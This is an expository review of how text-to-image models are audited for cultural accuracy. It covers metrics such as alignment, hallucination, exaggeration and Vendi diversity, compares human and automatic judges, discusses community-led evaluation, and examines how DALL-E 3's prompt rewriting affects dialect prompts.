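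### Scoring an activity

CULTIVate's prompts follow the template "A photorealistic photo of {activity} in {country}." For each prompt, Malakouti and colleagues generated ten images with each of three open models and one with each of three commercial models, more than 19,000 in all.

Since an activity can have several correct versions, the researchers compare each picture with a list of things it might show. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, generate up to ten short descriptions for each of five aspects: background, clothing, objects, interactions and spatial layout. GPT-4o then removes errors and duplicates. A vision-language model separately lists what it detects in the picture, and a program matches items on the two lists by how similar their sentence embeddings are.

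Alignment is the share of the reference descriptions that have a match in the picture. Hallucination is the share of the picture's descriptions that have no match in the reference list. Suppose the list for an Iranian meal has ten entries, four of which have a match, and the model sees eight things in the picture, three of which have none. Alignment is 4/10, or 0.40, and hallucination is 3/8, or 0.375. (The researchers calculate both for each aspect and average the results.)

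For the exaggeration score, a language model makes a second list, this one of features that a generator might overdo, such as giant domes for Iran. VQAScore measures how strongly each feature appears in the generated picture and in real photographs of the activity. The exaggeration score is the largest amount by which any feature's score in the picture exceeds its average in the photographs, or 0 if none does. If giant domes score 0.30 in the picture and average 0.20 in the photographs, and no other feature has a larger excess, the exaggeration score is 0.10.

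Faithfulness combines the three:

faithfulness = [alignment + (1 − hallucination) + (1 − exaggeration)] / 3

The invented picture's average score is (0.40 + 0.625 + 0.90) / 3, or 0.64. This average excludes the fourth measure, diversity, which shows how evenly the reference descriptions appear across ten pictures. Diversity ranges from 0 if only one description appears to 1 if all appear equally often.

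One picture can't show a family both at a table and on the floor, so an alignment of 0.40 doesn't necessarily mean a poor depiction. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, alignment in the study's Global North countries rises from 0.31 for a single picture to 0.64 for ten taken together. The hallucination score can also be too high, because correct details missing from the list count as errors.

The exaggeration scores may be too low. The researchers collected 20 photographs per activity and kept the five with the highest CLIPScore. They found that scores of this type tend to be higher for exaggerated images, so the photographs they kept as the standard may be unusually stereotypical.

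Faithfulness nevertheless tracks human opinion fairly well. Malakouti and colleagues report that its correlation with human ratings is 0.47, compared with 0.20 for a vision-language model asked to rate the picture directly. They describe this as "27% higher", but 0.27 is the absolute difference, and the correlation more than doubles. Asking the stronger GPT-4o for a rating worked about as well as the new measure, with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation between two human raters was 0.58.

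### How large is the Global North's advantage?

CULTIVate groups countries by level of development, following a United Nations classification. Its Global North includes five countries (the United States, Germany, France, Italy and Spain), and its Global South includes eleven, among them China, Turkey and Nigeria. The table gives the scores for single pictures, with the Global North first.

| Model | Alignment | Hallucination | Exaggeration | Faithfulness |
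|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.31 / 0.26 | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.63 | 0.04 / 0.06 | 0.57 / 0.52 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.06 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.55 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.59 / 0.55 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.36 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.61 / 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.40 / 0.35 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.12 | 0.61 / 0.57 |

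All six models do better for the Global North on every measure. The paper's text gives the alignment advantage as 4 to 8 percent, but these averages differ by 4 to 6 percentage points, or 12.5 to 20 percent of the Global South scores.

Language models wrote the reference lists, which may be more accurate for some countries than others. People from seven countries checked GPT-4o's descriptions and marked about 92 percent as correct for Nigeria, India and Brazil, 91 percent for the United States and 85 percent for Iran. Errors in the lists therefore don't seem to be the main cause of the gap.

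In human ratings, the gap between the Global North and the Global South comes mostly from the United States. People in eleven countries rated how well pictures from the three open models showed an activity in their own country. The average was 3.28 out of 5 for the Global North and 3.04 for the Global South. The United States scored 3.96, far above Germany (3.25), France (3.09) and Spain (3.03). Brazil (3.61) and Nigeria (3.53) also scored higher than all three. Counting each country equally, the Global North averages 3.12 without the United States, and the Global South averages 3.08.

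CuRe's ratings follow a similar pattern. For FLUX.1, they average 3.29 for items from North America, 2.84 for Asia, 2.83 for Africa and 2.77 for Europe. Across the three rated models, India has the highest average of the 64 countries, at 3.91, while Sweden averages 2.09. Many of these national averages are based on only a few items.

Differences in how strictly raters score affect these comparisons, as they do CultDiff's. The automatic scores avoid that problem, but they differ from the human ratings for particular countries. Nigeria is in the lower half on most of the automatic alignment scores but third of eleven in the human ratings. China is among the best on the alignment scores but eighth in the human ratings. The evidence for an advantage is stronger for the United States than for the Global North as a whole.

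Studies also group countries differently. Bayramli and colleagues count Mexico and China as overrepresented, while CULTIVate puts both in the Global South. Mexico's high ranks in CultDiff would therefore widen the gap under the first grouping and narrow it under the second.

### Accuracy without variety

A set of pictures can be accurate one by one and still give a narrow view of a culture. CUBE measures variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of picture a set contains. The auditor puts the similarity of every pair of pictures, from 0 to 1, into a matrix and divides it by the number of pictures. The matrix has eigenvalues λ, which add up to 1, and the score is

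Vendi = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

For two pictures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If the pictures are identical, these are 1 and 0, and the score is 1. If the pictures have nothing in common, both are 0.5, and the score is 2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so the set counts as somewhat more than one kind of picture.

A diversity score depends on what the auditor treats as similar. Malakouti and colleagues describe CUBE's scores as measuring diversity across continents. If dishes from the same continent count as identical, a Japanese dish and an Indian dish together score 1, while a Japanese dish and a Nigerian dish score 2.

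CUBE also has a version that multiplies the Vendi score by a measure of picture quality. Rege and colleagues found almost no correlation between either version and their ratings of cultural representativeness (−0.02 to 0.03), which they consider a weakness of the scores. But there is no reason to expect a measure of variety to track accuracy, since inaccurate pictures can vary as much as accurate ones.

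Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026), in *T2I-BiasBench*, show how far the two can diverge. They gave four models the prompt "People celebrating a festival in India," generating about 100 pictures with each of three open models and 15 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A language model wrote a caption for each picture, and a program searched the captions for particular terms. Accuracy is the share of captions with at least one correct Indian marker, such as a festival or a type of dress. Narrowness compares the number of stereotypical terms in the captions, S, with the number of terms that indicate diversity, D:

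narrowness = S / (S + D)

Nearly all of Stable Diffusion 1.5's pictures showed Holi, the festival of colors, or Diwali, the festival of lights, so it scored 0.96 for accuracy and 0.83 for narrowness. All of Gemini's pictures showed one of the two festivals, and it scored 1.00 on both measures. The paper says that a model this narrow would get a low accuracy score, but its accuracy formula requires only one correct marker per picture, so a model that shows Holi every time gets a perfect score.

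The size of the problem is less certain. If Gemini drew a festival other than Holi or Diwali 18 percent of the time, a set of 15 pictures would still show no other festival about one time in 20. Holi and Diwali are among India's most widely celebrated festivals, so they should appear often in any representative set, and a narrowness of zero is the wrong target. A low value is not always good either, because a picture too vague to identify any festival may add no stereotypical terms. Koala Lightning, a small open model, had the lowest narrowness, 0.54.

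Jaiswal and colleagues also calculated a Vendi score, but from the wording of the captions. On a scale from 0 to 1, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.94 across all their models and prompts, even where the pictures were very similar. Differences in wording raise this version of the score even when the captions describe the same festival.

Accuracy and variety also diverge in CULTIVate. For Global North countries, Qwen-Image has a single-picture alignment of 0.36, against 0.31 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Ten pictures add 0.28 for Qwen-Image and 0.33 for Stable Diffusion, so both end at 0.64. Someone who wants one picture of a German wedding would do better with Qwen-Image, but someone who wants ten would get about the same coverage from either. (The researchers used a distilled version of Qwen-Image, which may have reduced its variety.)

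Rege and colleagues describe a trade-off between factuality and diversity because items with more varied pictures got lower ratings. However, their diversity measure pools pictures from four prompts, ranging from the item's name alone to a full description. For banku, the pictures could show a bank, a man and some dumplings. Such a set would be varied because the model hasn't learned the word, so the correlation may reflect gaps in what the model has learned rather than a trade-off.

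### Can these audits rank the models?

CULTIVate offers the best comparison because all six models received the same prompts. GPT Image 1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image have the highest faithfulness, and Qwen-Image and DALL-E 3 score slightly lower. Gemini covers more of the reference descriptions, while GPT Image 1 exaggerates less. Exaggeration hardly affects the combined score because its averages range only from 0.04 to 0.12, so the separate exaggeration column is more useful to readers concerned mainly with stereotypes. The commercial models contributed only one picture per prompt, and their services may have rewritten the prompts, so differences of a point or two mean little.

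Ranking models across studies is harder to justify. In CuRe, people preferred Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to FLUX.1 [dev]. In CULTIVate, the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tied with FLUX.1. The two studies used different versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, different prompts and different scoring, so their results neither confirm nor contradict each other. CultDiff ranks countries within each model, so its rankings don't show which model is best.

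The same model can also score very well or poorly depending on the request. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was 96 percent accurate when asked for a festival in India but scored 2.18 out of 5 on CuRe's named items. An image can pass the first test by showing colored powder or a row of lamps, while the second requires the model to depict a particular embroidery or noodle dish.

A model's general image quality is a poor guide to its cultural accuracy. Rege and colleagues compared their ratings with a public leaderboard where people choose the better of two pictures. The leaderboard scores imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat Stable Diffusion 1.5 about 93 percent of the time, but raters scored it only about a quarter of a point higher for cultural representativeness on the five-point scale. Raters also found the newer model's pictures slightly more stereotypical than the older model's for items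 from the Global North (1.75 against 1.65), but slightly less stereotypical for items from the Global South (1.91 against 2.02).

The newest image generator in these four audits dates from 2025, so the audits don't show how accurately GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2 would depict the same things.

### Countries as stand-ins for cultures

All of these benchmarks treat countries as cultures. This is practical because users type country names and researchers can recruit raters by nationality. Bayramli and colleagues use "country" and "culture" interchangeably but acknowledge that people in one country may see the same object differently because of their region or ethnicity.

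Some items in CuRe show where country fails as a stand-in for culture. The dataset assigns Hmong textile art to Vietnam and Sámi headwear to Finland, although the Hmong and the Sámi each live in several countries. Its raters qualify by nationality, so a Finn with no connection to the Sámi could judge the headwear. Rege and colleagues asked raters whether they identified with their country's culture, whereas most earlier studies had assumed they did. But a Finn can answer yes and still know little about Sámi clothing.

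People from the same country show only weak to moderate agreement about the pictures, which suggests that nationality is an imperfect substitute for culture. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. In CULTIVate it ranged from 0.15 to 0.62 across countries. Malakouti and colleagues cite ranges of 0.09 to 0.58 for CUBE and 0.24 to 0.42 for CulturalFrames, another 2025 benchmark.

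Low agreement among raters is only partly evidence of cultural differences within a country, because people also use rating scales differently. In CuRe, two Americans both described a picture of cowboy hats as accurate, but one rated it 1 and the other 5. The ratings for a picture of the Kaapse Klopse, a carnival in Cape Town, may be stronger evidence of a cultural difference. One South African rated it 1 because the person in it was of the wrong race, while another found it accurate and rated it 5. With three raters per item, the average depends heavily on which South Africans happen to take part.

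*Where Culture Fades* instead uses 15 regions defined by language and culture, with about 7,900 annotated pictures. These regions can keep together people separated by a border, but one based on Arabic or Spanish would still combine many different cultures. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) points out that benchmarks such as CUBE test only one culture per picture. A user planning a wedding between a Korean and a Nigerian needs a model that can show both cultures in one scene without mixing up their details.

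Country-level results are still useful for measuring how a model responds when a prompt names a country or something associated with it. But a high score for India could come entirely from Holi, Diwali and a few famous dishes, and a user from Nagaland or Kerala would learn very little from it about how the model draws the festivals there.

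## Can automatic scores judge cultural accuracy?

An automatic judge can miss mistakes made by the image model it evaluates, because both learn largely from pictures and text on the web. If neither has learned that a Hindu wedding takes place around a sacred fire, the image model leaves the fire out and the judge does not lower the picture's score.

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind when they had GPT-4o write criteria for pictures of a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing notes by touch. The criteria required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person, so a judge that applied them would mark down accurate pictures.

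Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily make automatic scores more trustworthy, because the models can agree with one another and still disagree with people. Lyu and colleagues had three vision-language models and a group of people judge which picture in each of 60 pairs expressed a social value more strongly. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The models agreed with one another at 0.55, but their majority verdict agreed with the human majority at only 0.15. People rated the two pictures about equal in half of the pairs, while the models did so in only five.

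Success on another task also doesn't show that a score can judge cultural accuracy. VQAScore closely matched human ratings on dialect words, but that task only required it to recognize things like sneakers and eggplants. CLIPScore stayed almost the same while repeated editing ruined pictures. To test whether such scores can judge culture, researchers need ratings of cultural content from people who know it.

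### What the prompt leaves unsaid

*CULTURALFRAMES* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed set of such ratings. Its 983 prompts cover family life, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries, with 90 to 110 prompts for each: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Iran, Japan, Poland and South Africa.

The researchers started from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource about the customs of migrant communities. GPT-4o turned its statements into prompts describing short scenes. A passage on how Indians greet their elders, for example, became "Grandchildren touching grandfather's feet at an Indian temple." Three people from the relevant country checked each prompt, and the researchers kept it if at least two approved.

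The benchmark separates expectations stated in the prompt from those left unstated, which Nayak and colleagues call implicit expectations. For example, the prompt "a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding" mentions the couple and their vows, but someone who knows these weddings also expects the fire and the priest.

A judge may need cultural knowledge to catch either kind of failure. For a prompt about Chinese families sharing dumplings at New Year, raters complained that the picture showed baozi (filled buns). This is an explicit failure because dumplings are in the prompt, but a judge that can't tell the two foods apart will miss it.

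Four models generated the scenes: FLUX.1 [dev], Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Google's Imagen 3 and OpenAI's GPT Image. Each produced one picture per prompt, except where a safety filter blocked it, which left 3,637 pictures. Three people from the relevant country rated each picture, giving 10,911 ratings. Raters had to be nationals who were born in the country, had spent most of their childhood there and currently lived there. The researchers relaxed the residence rule for China to find enough people.

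Raters gave each picture 0, 0.5 or 1 for how well it matched the prompt, including the prompt's implicit expectations. If they gave less than 1, they said which kind of expectation the picture missed and explained why. They also flagged stereotypes, rated image quality and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

### How often did the pictures fall short?

Raters gave less than full marks 44 percent of the time. Of these cases, 50.3 percent involved only explicit expectations, 31.2 percent only implicit ones and 17.9 percent both.

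According to the paper's abstract, models missed explicit expectations 68 percent of the time and implicit ones 49 percent of the time. But these figures are percentages of the failures, and they correspond to about 30 and 22 percent of all ratings.

GPT Image matched the prompts best, with an average score of 0.85, followed by Imagen 3 (0.79), Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.66) and FLUX.1 (0.63). Explicit failures made up about half of GPT Image's failures and more than half for the two open models. As models follow prompts more closely, explicit failures apparently decrease first.

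To check whether one picture per prompt was enough to show a pattern, the researchers generated four pictures for each of 20 prompts with known problems. For every prompt, at least three of the four pictures had the same problem.

The types of failure also varied by country. About two thirds of the comments from Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil were about something stated in the prompt. In Japan and Iran, only about a third were, and most complaints were about missing rituals, clothing or local settings. A score that checks only the words of the prompt would therefore miss more of the failures in pictures of Japan and Iran, and make the models look less biased than they are.

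### How well do scores track the raters?

Nayak and colleagues compared several automatic scores with the human ratings using Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores order the pictures. The table gives the correlations for the two best scores, for the model underlying one of them, and for one human rater against another.

| Judge | Match with the prompt | Overall score |
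|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, a vision-language model trained on human ratings and preferences | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| VIEScore, in which GPT-4o gives a score and a reason | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model underlying UnifiedReward | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Another human rater | 0.38 | 0.42 |

VQAScore, TIFA, CLIPScore and HPSv2 (a version of CLIP trained on people's preferences) all did worse than UnifiedReward and VIEScore at judging how well images matched the prompt. TIFA has an obvious disadvantage because its questions are based on the prompt, so none of them cover the fire. UnifiedReward had no specifically cultural training, yet its correlation was nearly double that of the model it was built on.

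A score could correlate with a person's ratings better than another person from the same country does, which is 0.38. If each rating consists of an opinion the raters share plus random noise, a correlation of 0.38 between two raters means that each has a correlation of √0.38, or 0.62, with the shared opinion. A score that captured this opinion perfectly would reach 0.62 against a single rater and about 0.80 against the average of three. The best scores are well short of that, although they appear almost as good as another person from the same country.

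VIEScore's reasons were weaker still. Language models rated their overlap with the human raters' explanations at 2.19 out of 5 on average. Giving GPT-4o the raters' instructions, which explain implicit expectations, raised the overlap to 2.37 and the correlation from 0.30 to 0.32. Missing instructions therefore explain only a little of the gap.

### Looking things up

One way to improve a judge is to give it knowledge it lacks. *CAIRe* does this in four steps:

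1. An image encoder converts the picture into an embedding and finds the 20 most similar entries in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base with pictures and descriptions of six million things.
2. From these, the program selects the entry whose name best fits the picture, so that a photo of a mango leads to "mango" instead of "fruit."
3. It retrieves the Wikipedia article for that entry.
4. A vision-language model reads the article, looks at the picture and rates its relevance to each culture on the auditor's list from 1 to 5.

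The researchers first tested the method on real photographs of 68 rare items, such as azulejos, the painted tiles of Portugal and Spain. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of assigned cultures that are correct with the share of correct cultures found. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 41.0 without the item's Wikipedia article and 65.5 with it. A related language model that read the article but never saw the picture scored 68.9. For these rare items, identifying the object and reading about it helped more than looking at it.

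This test favors the method somewhat, because GPT-4o proposed the correct answers and the researchers checked them against Wikipedia, which the judge also uses. In the second test, people in ten countries rated pictures of common things, such as breakfasts and weddings, for relevance to their own country. For generated pictures, the judge's scores correlated with these ratings at 0.56, compared with 0.52 for the same model without retrieval. For photographs, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.61. Retrieval helps a lot with obscure objects but only slightly with familiar ones.

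Relevance to a culture is also different from accuracy. A picture of a Hindu wedding that leaves out the fire is still highly relevant to India. The article might mention the fire, but the judge is not prompted to look for missing elements. The method is better suited to detecting details borrowed from another culture, because it scores every culture separately and could show that a supposedly Swiss costume is more relevant to Germany. However, it has the same gaps as Wikipedia, and a generated object may not match anything in the knowledge base.

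### Training a judge on cultural ratings

In *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, Chang and Chen (2026) instead trained a judge on the CulturalFrames ratings. They started with Phi-3.5-vision, a small vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters, and changed how it produces a score.

The model first receives a fixed instruction to consider the unstated cultural context, including family, greetings, etiquette, religion and festivals. It then processes the prompt and the picture. Small details such as utensils may have faded from its internal summary by the last layer, so an added component puts information from the early, more detailed representation of the picture back into that summary. A final layer turns the result into a single number, the reward.

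The training data consist of two pictures made from the same prompt, one of which the raters preferred. For each pair, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r₁ is the reward for the preferred picture and r₂ the reward for the other. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt describes children playing taiko drums at a Japanese festival, and a rater objected to a picture in which the sticks don't hit the drums. The judge gave that picture 0.44 and the preferred one 1.14. The difference of 0.70 corresponds to a 67 percent probability that the preferred picture is better, and a loss of 0.40. A larger difference in favor of the preferred picture would lower the loss.

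| Judge | Correct choices between two pictures | Pearson correlation | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.60% | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| PickScore, trained on general preferences | 67.96% | 0.223 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% | 0.405 | 0.267 |
| VQAScore | 76.83% | 0.432 | 0.363 |
| Chang and Chen's judge | 83.49% | 0.527 | 0.375 |

Without the fixed instruction, accuracy fell to 74.68 percent. The researchers removed the instruction only after training, so part of the loss may come from giving the model an input it wasn't used to. The drop therefore doesn't prove that the instruction teaches the model much about culture.

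### How can 83 percent accuracy go with a correlation of 0.53?

Pairwise accuracy measures only how often the rewards identify the better of two pictures from the same prompt, while Pearson's correlation measures how closely the rewards rise and fall with the human ratings across all the pictures, including those from different prompts.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be:

| Prompt | Picture | Human rating | Reward |
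|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding | First | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Wedding | Second | 0.5 | 0.70 |
| Festival | First | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Festival | Second | 0.0 | 0.75 |

The judge picks the better picture for both prompts, so its pairwise accuracy is 100 percent. The Pearson correlation is only 0.51, because the judge scores the festival pictures too high.

The training does not discourage this, because the loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every festival reward would leave the loss unchanged. The rewards are therefore much better suited to choosing among pictures of one scene than to comparing averages between countries such as Iran and Canada, which audits usually need to do.

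The Kendall correlation supports the same conclusion. It is the share of picture pairs that the judge orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.375 means that the judge orders about 69 percent of pairs correctly when the pictures can come from any prompt.

Removing close cases also raised the accuracy. Chang and Chen dropped about 9 percent of the pairs, whose human scores were too close, and kept 3,323 with a fairly clear winner. This probably raised VQAScore's results too. Its Pearson correlation is 0.432 here, while its rank correlation in the original study was below 0.31, though the comparison is rough because the coefficients differ. The new judge was also trained on 70 percent of these pairs, while its competitors weren't trained on any. Chang and Chen don't mention keeping all pairs from one prompt on the same side of the training-test split,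 so some test pictures may have appeared in training.

Choosing among pictures is still useful, because a service can generate several and show the user the best one. *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026) tested this on 300 CulturalFrames prompts with three or four pictures each. A random choice had an average human rating of 0.730, and always choosing the best picture would have given 0.929. A judge model with 4 billion parameters reached only 0.770. It chose the first picture presented 49 percent of the time, when 28 percent would be expected, and changing the order of the pictures changed its choice for 60 percent of the prompts.

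A version with 8 billion parameters had almost no such preference and gained 0.097 over chance, about half of the possible improvement. Choosing by CLIP similarity gained 0.069, which is surprising because CLIPScore was near random in Chang and Chen's test. But choosing this way also raised the rate of stereotype flags from 12.5 to about 15 percent.

### What people asked for

All of these judges use human ratings as the standard. In *Back to the Communities*, Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) asked what such ratings leave out. Their project involved 59 people from 19 countries. In the first stage, 34 of them used three online workshops to generate pictures with Google's Gemini and discuss how to evaluate them.

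The researchers had planned to turn a long list of cultural elements into a benchmark. Participants added to the list but advised against using it as a universal test, and those with expertise in cultural studies were especially wary. Participants wanted communities to take part both before and after a model's release and to keep control of their cultural data. They also wanted developers to employ historians, anthropologists and local artists. One participant suggested that a model should refuse to depict a community it lacks information about, or one that doesn't want to be depicted.

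Some reactions didn't fit any criterion. A Swiss participant found all the pictures "kind of off" and unsettling but couldn't explain why. Others could say where a picture seemed to come from. When Gemini drew children using technology in a Congolese village, one participant thought it reflected daily life in rural Africa, while another was reminded of the regimented photographs that aid organizations use. A participant from Myanmar had tried almost every image generator and never got an accurate picture of Rohingya culture, but scoring each picture wouldn't record how many attempts he had made.

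The researchers then developed a six-step method. Evaluators write down who they are, agree on the prompts and note what they expect to see. They then generate at least three pictures per prompt, rate each one and discuss the results as a group. Writing down expectations first makes it easier to notice what is missing from the pictures.

Eight groups, each with a member of the research team and outside evaluators, applied it to 312 Gemini pictures of their own countries. They found stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. The Swiss group found a stereotype in every picture but called none demeaning, because the pictures resembled the idealized image Switzerland uses to attract tourists. The Ugandan group called 60 percent of its pictures demeaning. Gemini had drawn rural poverty even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala, and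 one evaluator feared that such pictures would put tourists off. Counting stereotypes alone would have made the Swiss pictures look worse than the Ugandan ones.

### Who may judge a depiction?

People from the culture are more likely than a model or an outsider to notice a wrong detail, and they live with the consequences of how others see them. But they often disagree. Krippendorff's alpha for how well images matched the prompt was 0.32 across CulturalFrames. In Kiden and colleagues' groups, the average alpha over seven questions ranged from −0.06 (slightly worse than chance) for Nigeria to 0.53 for Pakistan, although values from groups this small are very unstable.

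Some disagreements between evaluators have a right answer, and a majority vote can produce the wrong one. For example, one picture of "a person in Switzerland" showed Bavarian lederhosen. Two French-speaking Swiss evaluators rated its coherence 5 and 4 out of 5, while the only German-speaking evaluator recognized the costume and gave it 1.

In other cases, evaluators disagreed about questions that no fact would settle, and averaging their answers produces a number that represents nobody's view. The youngest South Korean evaluator objected to a portrait with double eyelids because it reinforced a harmful beauty standard, but two evaluators aged 57 saw nothing demeaning in it. In the Nigerian group, two men found a portrait acceptable, while the only woman, who was also the only evaluator still living in Nigeria, found it demeaning.

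The makeup of a rating panel can change a country's score. In CulturalFrames, raters aged 45 or over gave images an average score of 0.68 for matching the prompt, while those under 25 gave 0.75. The gap was far larger in Chile, where the averages were 0.45 and 0.77. Chilean women gave an average of 0.80 and men 0.68. About 78 percent of the Chilean panel was male, so a balanced panel might well have produced a different result.

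How well a score agrees with human judgment also depends on which people the auditor asks. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five Chinese raters answered evaluative questions about 626 pictures of food, fashion and buildings from the two countries. Many items were chosen to divide the groups. Convenience-store food, for instance, suggests low quality in the United States but fresh, reliable meals in China. Raters within each group agreed well with one another, but the correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.12.

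Six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave scores closer to the American raters' on American pictures and much closer to the Chinese raters' on Chinese ones. The models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so they tended to agree with whichever group scored higher rather than with local raters as such. Asking them to answer as an American only partly corrected this.

Speed and repeatability are strong arguments for automatic scores. At 0.21 seconds per picture, Chang and Chen's judge could score all of CulturalFrames in about 13 minutes, and an auditor could rerun it for each new model. Kiden and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes far more resources and that their samples are small. Their participants also had to speak English, and most of those in the workshops considered themselves experts, so they were a select part of each community.

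Johnson and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches. They held workshops with 27 people, some of them blind or low-vision people in Britain and the rest residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu. From these they wrote short yes-or-no criteria for six objects. A guide cane, for example, must have white sections and must not look like a wooden walking stick. GPT-4o then applied the criteria to 50 pictures of each object, and its answers matched the researchers' 78 to 88 percent of the time.

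This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the pictures failed to meet the criteria. Rejecting everything would have matched the researchers' judgments on 92 percent of the braille notetaker pictures and every picture of the *Chundan Vallam*, Kerala's racing snake boat. GPT-4o matched them on 82 percent of the notetakers and 83 percent of the boats. It approved 17 percent of the boat pictures, though none met all the criteria.

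The criteria are still valuable because developers can use them to identify exactly what is wrong with a picture, and people can apply them where the model fails. But they work only for features that a community largely agrees on. Workshop participants disagreed on a third of the pictures they discussed, and the researchers left out the most contested features. For instance, participants couldn't agree whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was an appropriate depiction, so the tape doesn't affect the score.

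## What does hidden prompt rewriting do to dialect and culture?

Human raters and automatic judges are shown only the finished picture. If a request for a lawyer in Finland produces a picture with snow on the rooftops, the image model may have added the snow, or a language model may have written it into the prompt beforehand. Auditors can tell which happened by reading the rewritten prompts, or by comparing pictures generated with and without prompt revision.

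### Dialect words in DALL-E 3

Zhou and colleagues ran their dialect pairs through DALL-E 3 both ways. The table shows the VQAScores for concise prompts.

| Dialect | SAE, no revision | Dialect, no revision | Drop | SAE, revised | Dialect, revised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 82.80 | 67.09 | 18.97% | 81.83 | 63.74 | 22.11% |
| British | 88.86 | 85.68 | 3.58% | 90.08 | 84.24 | 6.48% |
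| Chicano | 86.87 | 50.43 | 41.95% | 83.96 | 61.41 | 26.86% |
| Indian | 86.34 | 58.80 | 31.90% | 89.28 | 68.70 | 23.05% |
| Singaporean | 86.38 | 64.30 | 25.56% | 85.69 | 74.77 | 12.74% |
| Average | 86.25 | 65.26 | 24.39% | 86.17 | 70.57 | 18.25% |

Prompt revision hardly changed the average SAE score, so the smaller overall drop came from higher scores on dialect prompts. Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English each gained about ten points. But AAE lost more than three points and British English more than one, and their drops grew. With detailed prompts, the overall drop also fell, from 13.27 to 10.77 percent, while the AAE drop rose from 8.85 to 11.93 percent.

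The loss for AAE is probably not due to chance. Zhou and colleagues also applied a general rewriting method, which OpenAI had described for DALL-E 3, to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and the video model Wan 2.1. The AAE score fell by two to three points in each. These tests used only about a tenth of the benchmark, probably with the same rewrites each time, so they aren't three independent confirmations. The British English score fell in two of the three models and rose by one point in the other.

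The paper doesn't explain why results are worse for AAE prompts. One possible reason is that words such as "whip" and "kicks" also have common meanings in standard English. If the rewriter picks the wrong meaning and adds detail to match, the image model is unlikely to depict the right one. Comparing the rewritten prompts for each dialect would test this.

### Was prompt revision really off?

Zhou and colleagues don't say how they turned prompt revision off. According to OpenAI's documentation, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, developers couldn't disable it. They could only discourage it by starting the prompt with a claim that they were testing extremely simple prompts and a request to add no detail.

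An OpenAI employee gave the same advice in another thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*. The advice worked for the user who had complained, but others in the thread reported that it failed for them. Microsoft also offered DALL-E 3 through its cloud service, Azure. In an older help page, *What is prompt transformation?*, Microsoft recommended the prefix but warned that the system might still alter details.

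The "no revision" columns therefore probably contain some revised prompts, so the table may understate how much revision helps in some cases and hurts in others. DALL-E 3 returned the prompt it had used, so the researchers could have measured how often the rewriter left a prompt unchanged, but the paper doesn't report this.

### Why translation recovers so little

A language model told to translate a prompt into SAE should help more than one that just adds detail. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zhou and colleagues found that general rewriting raised the average dialect score from 57.80 to 58.48, while translation by GPT-5 raised it to 64.60. (For translation by Llama 3, an open model from Meta, the paper reports an average of 60.91, but the five dialect scores it lists average 62.47.) The matching SAE prompts averaged 77.91, so even GPT-5 recovered only about a third of the loss.

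The researchers' own rewriting experiments produced errors like these:

| Dialect prompt | Meaning of the dialect word | Language model's version |
|---|---|---|
| "a photo of the matha" | Monastery | "a photo of the math" |
| "a woman getting help from the dai" | Midwife | "a woman receiving help from the dai" |
| "a guy feeling blur at the front of the class" | Confused | "a blurry guy at the front of the class" |
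| "two kids opening ang pow" | Red packets | "two happy children opening traditional red envelopes for Chinese New Year" |
| "a boy eating pani puri" | An Indian snack, which needs no translation | "a boy enjoying a type of spicy Indian street food" |

Leaving "dai" in place neither helps nor harms. "Blurry" is worse because it makes the image model blur the student. The ang pow rewrite at least gets the object right. The rewriter replaced pani puri with a general description, and the pictures showed crowded market stalls without the dish.

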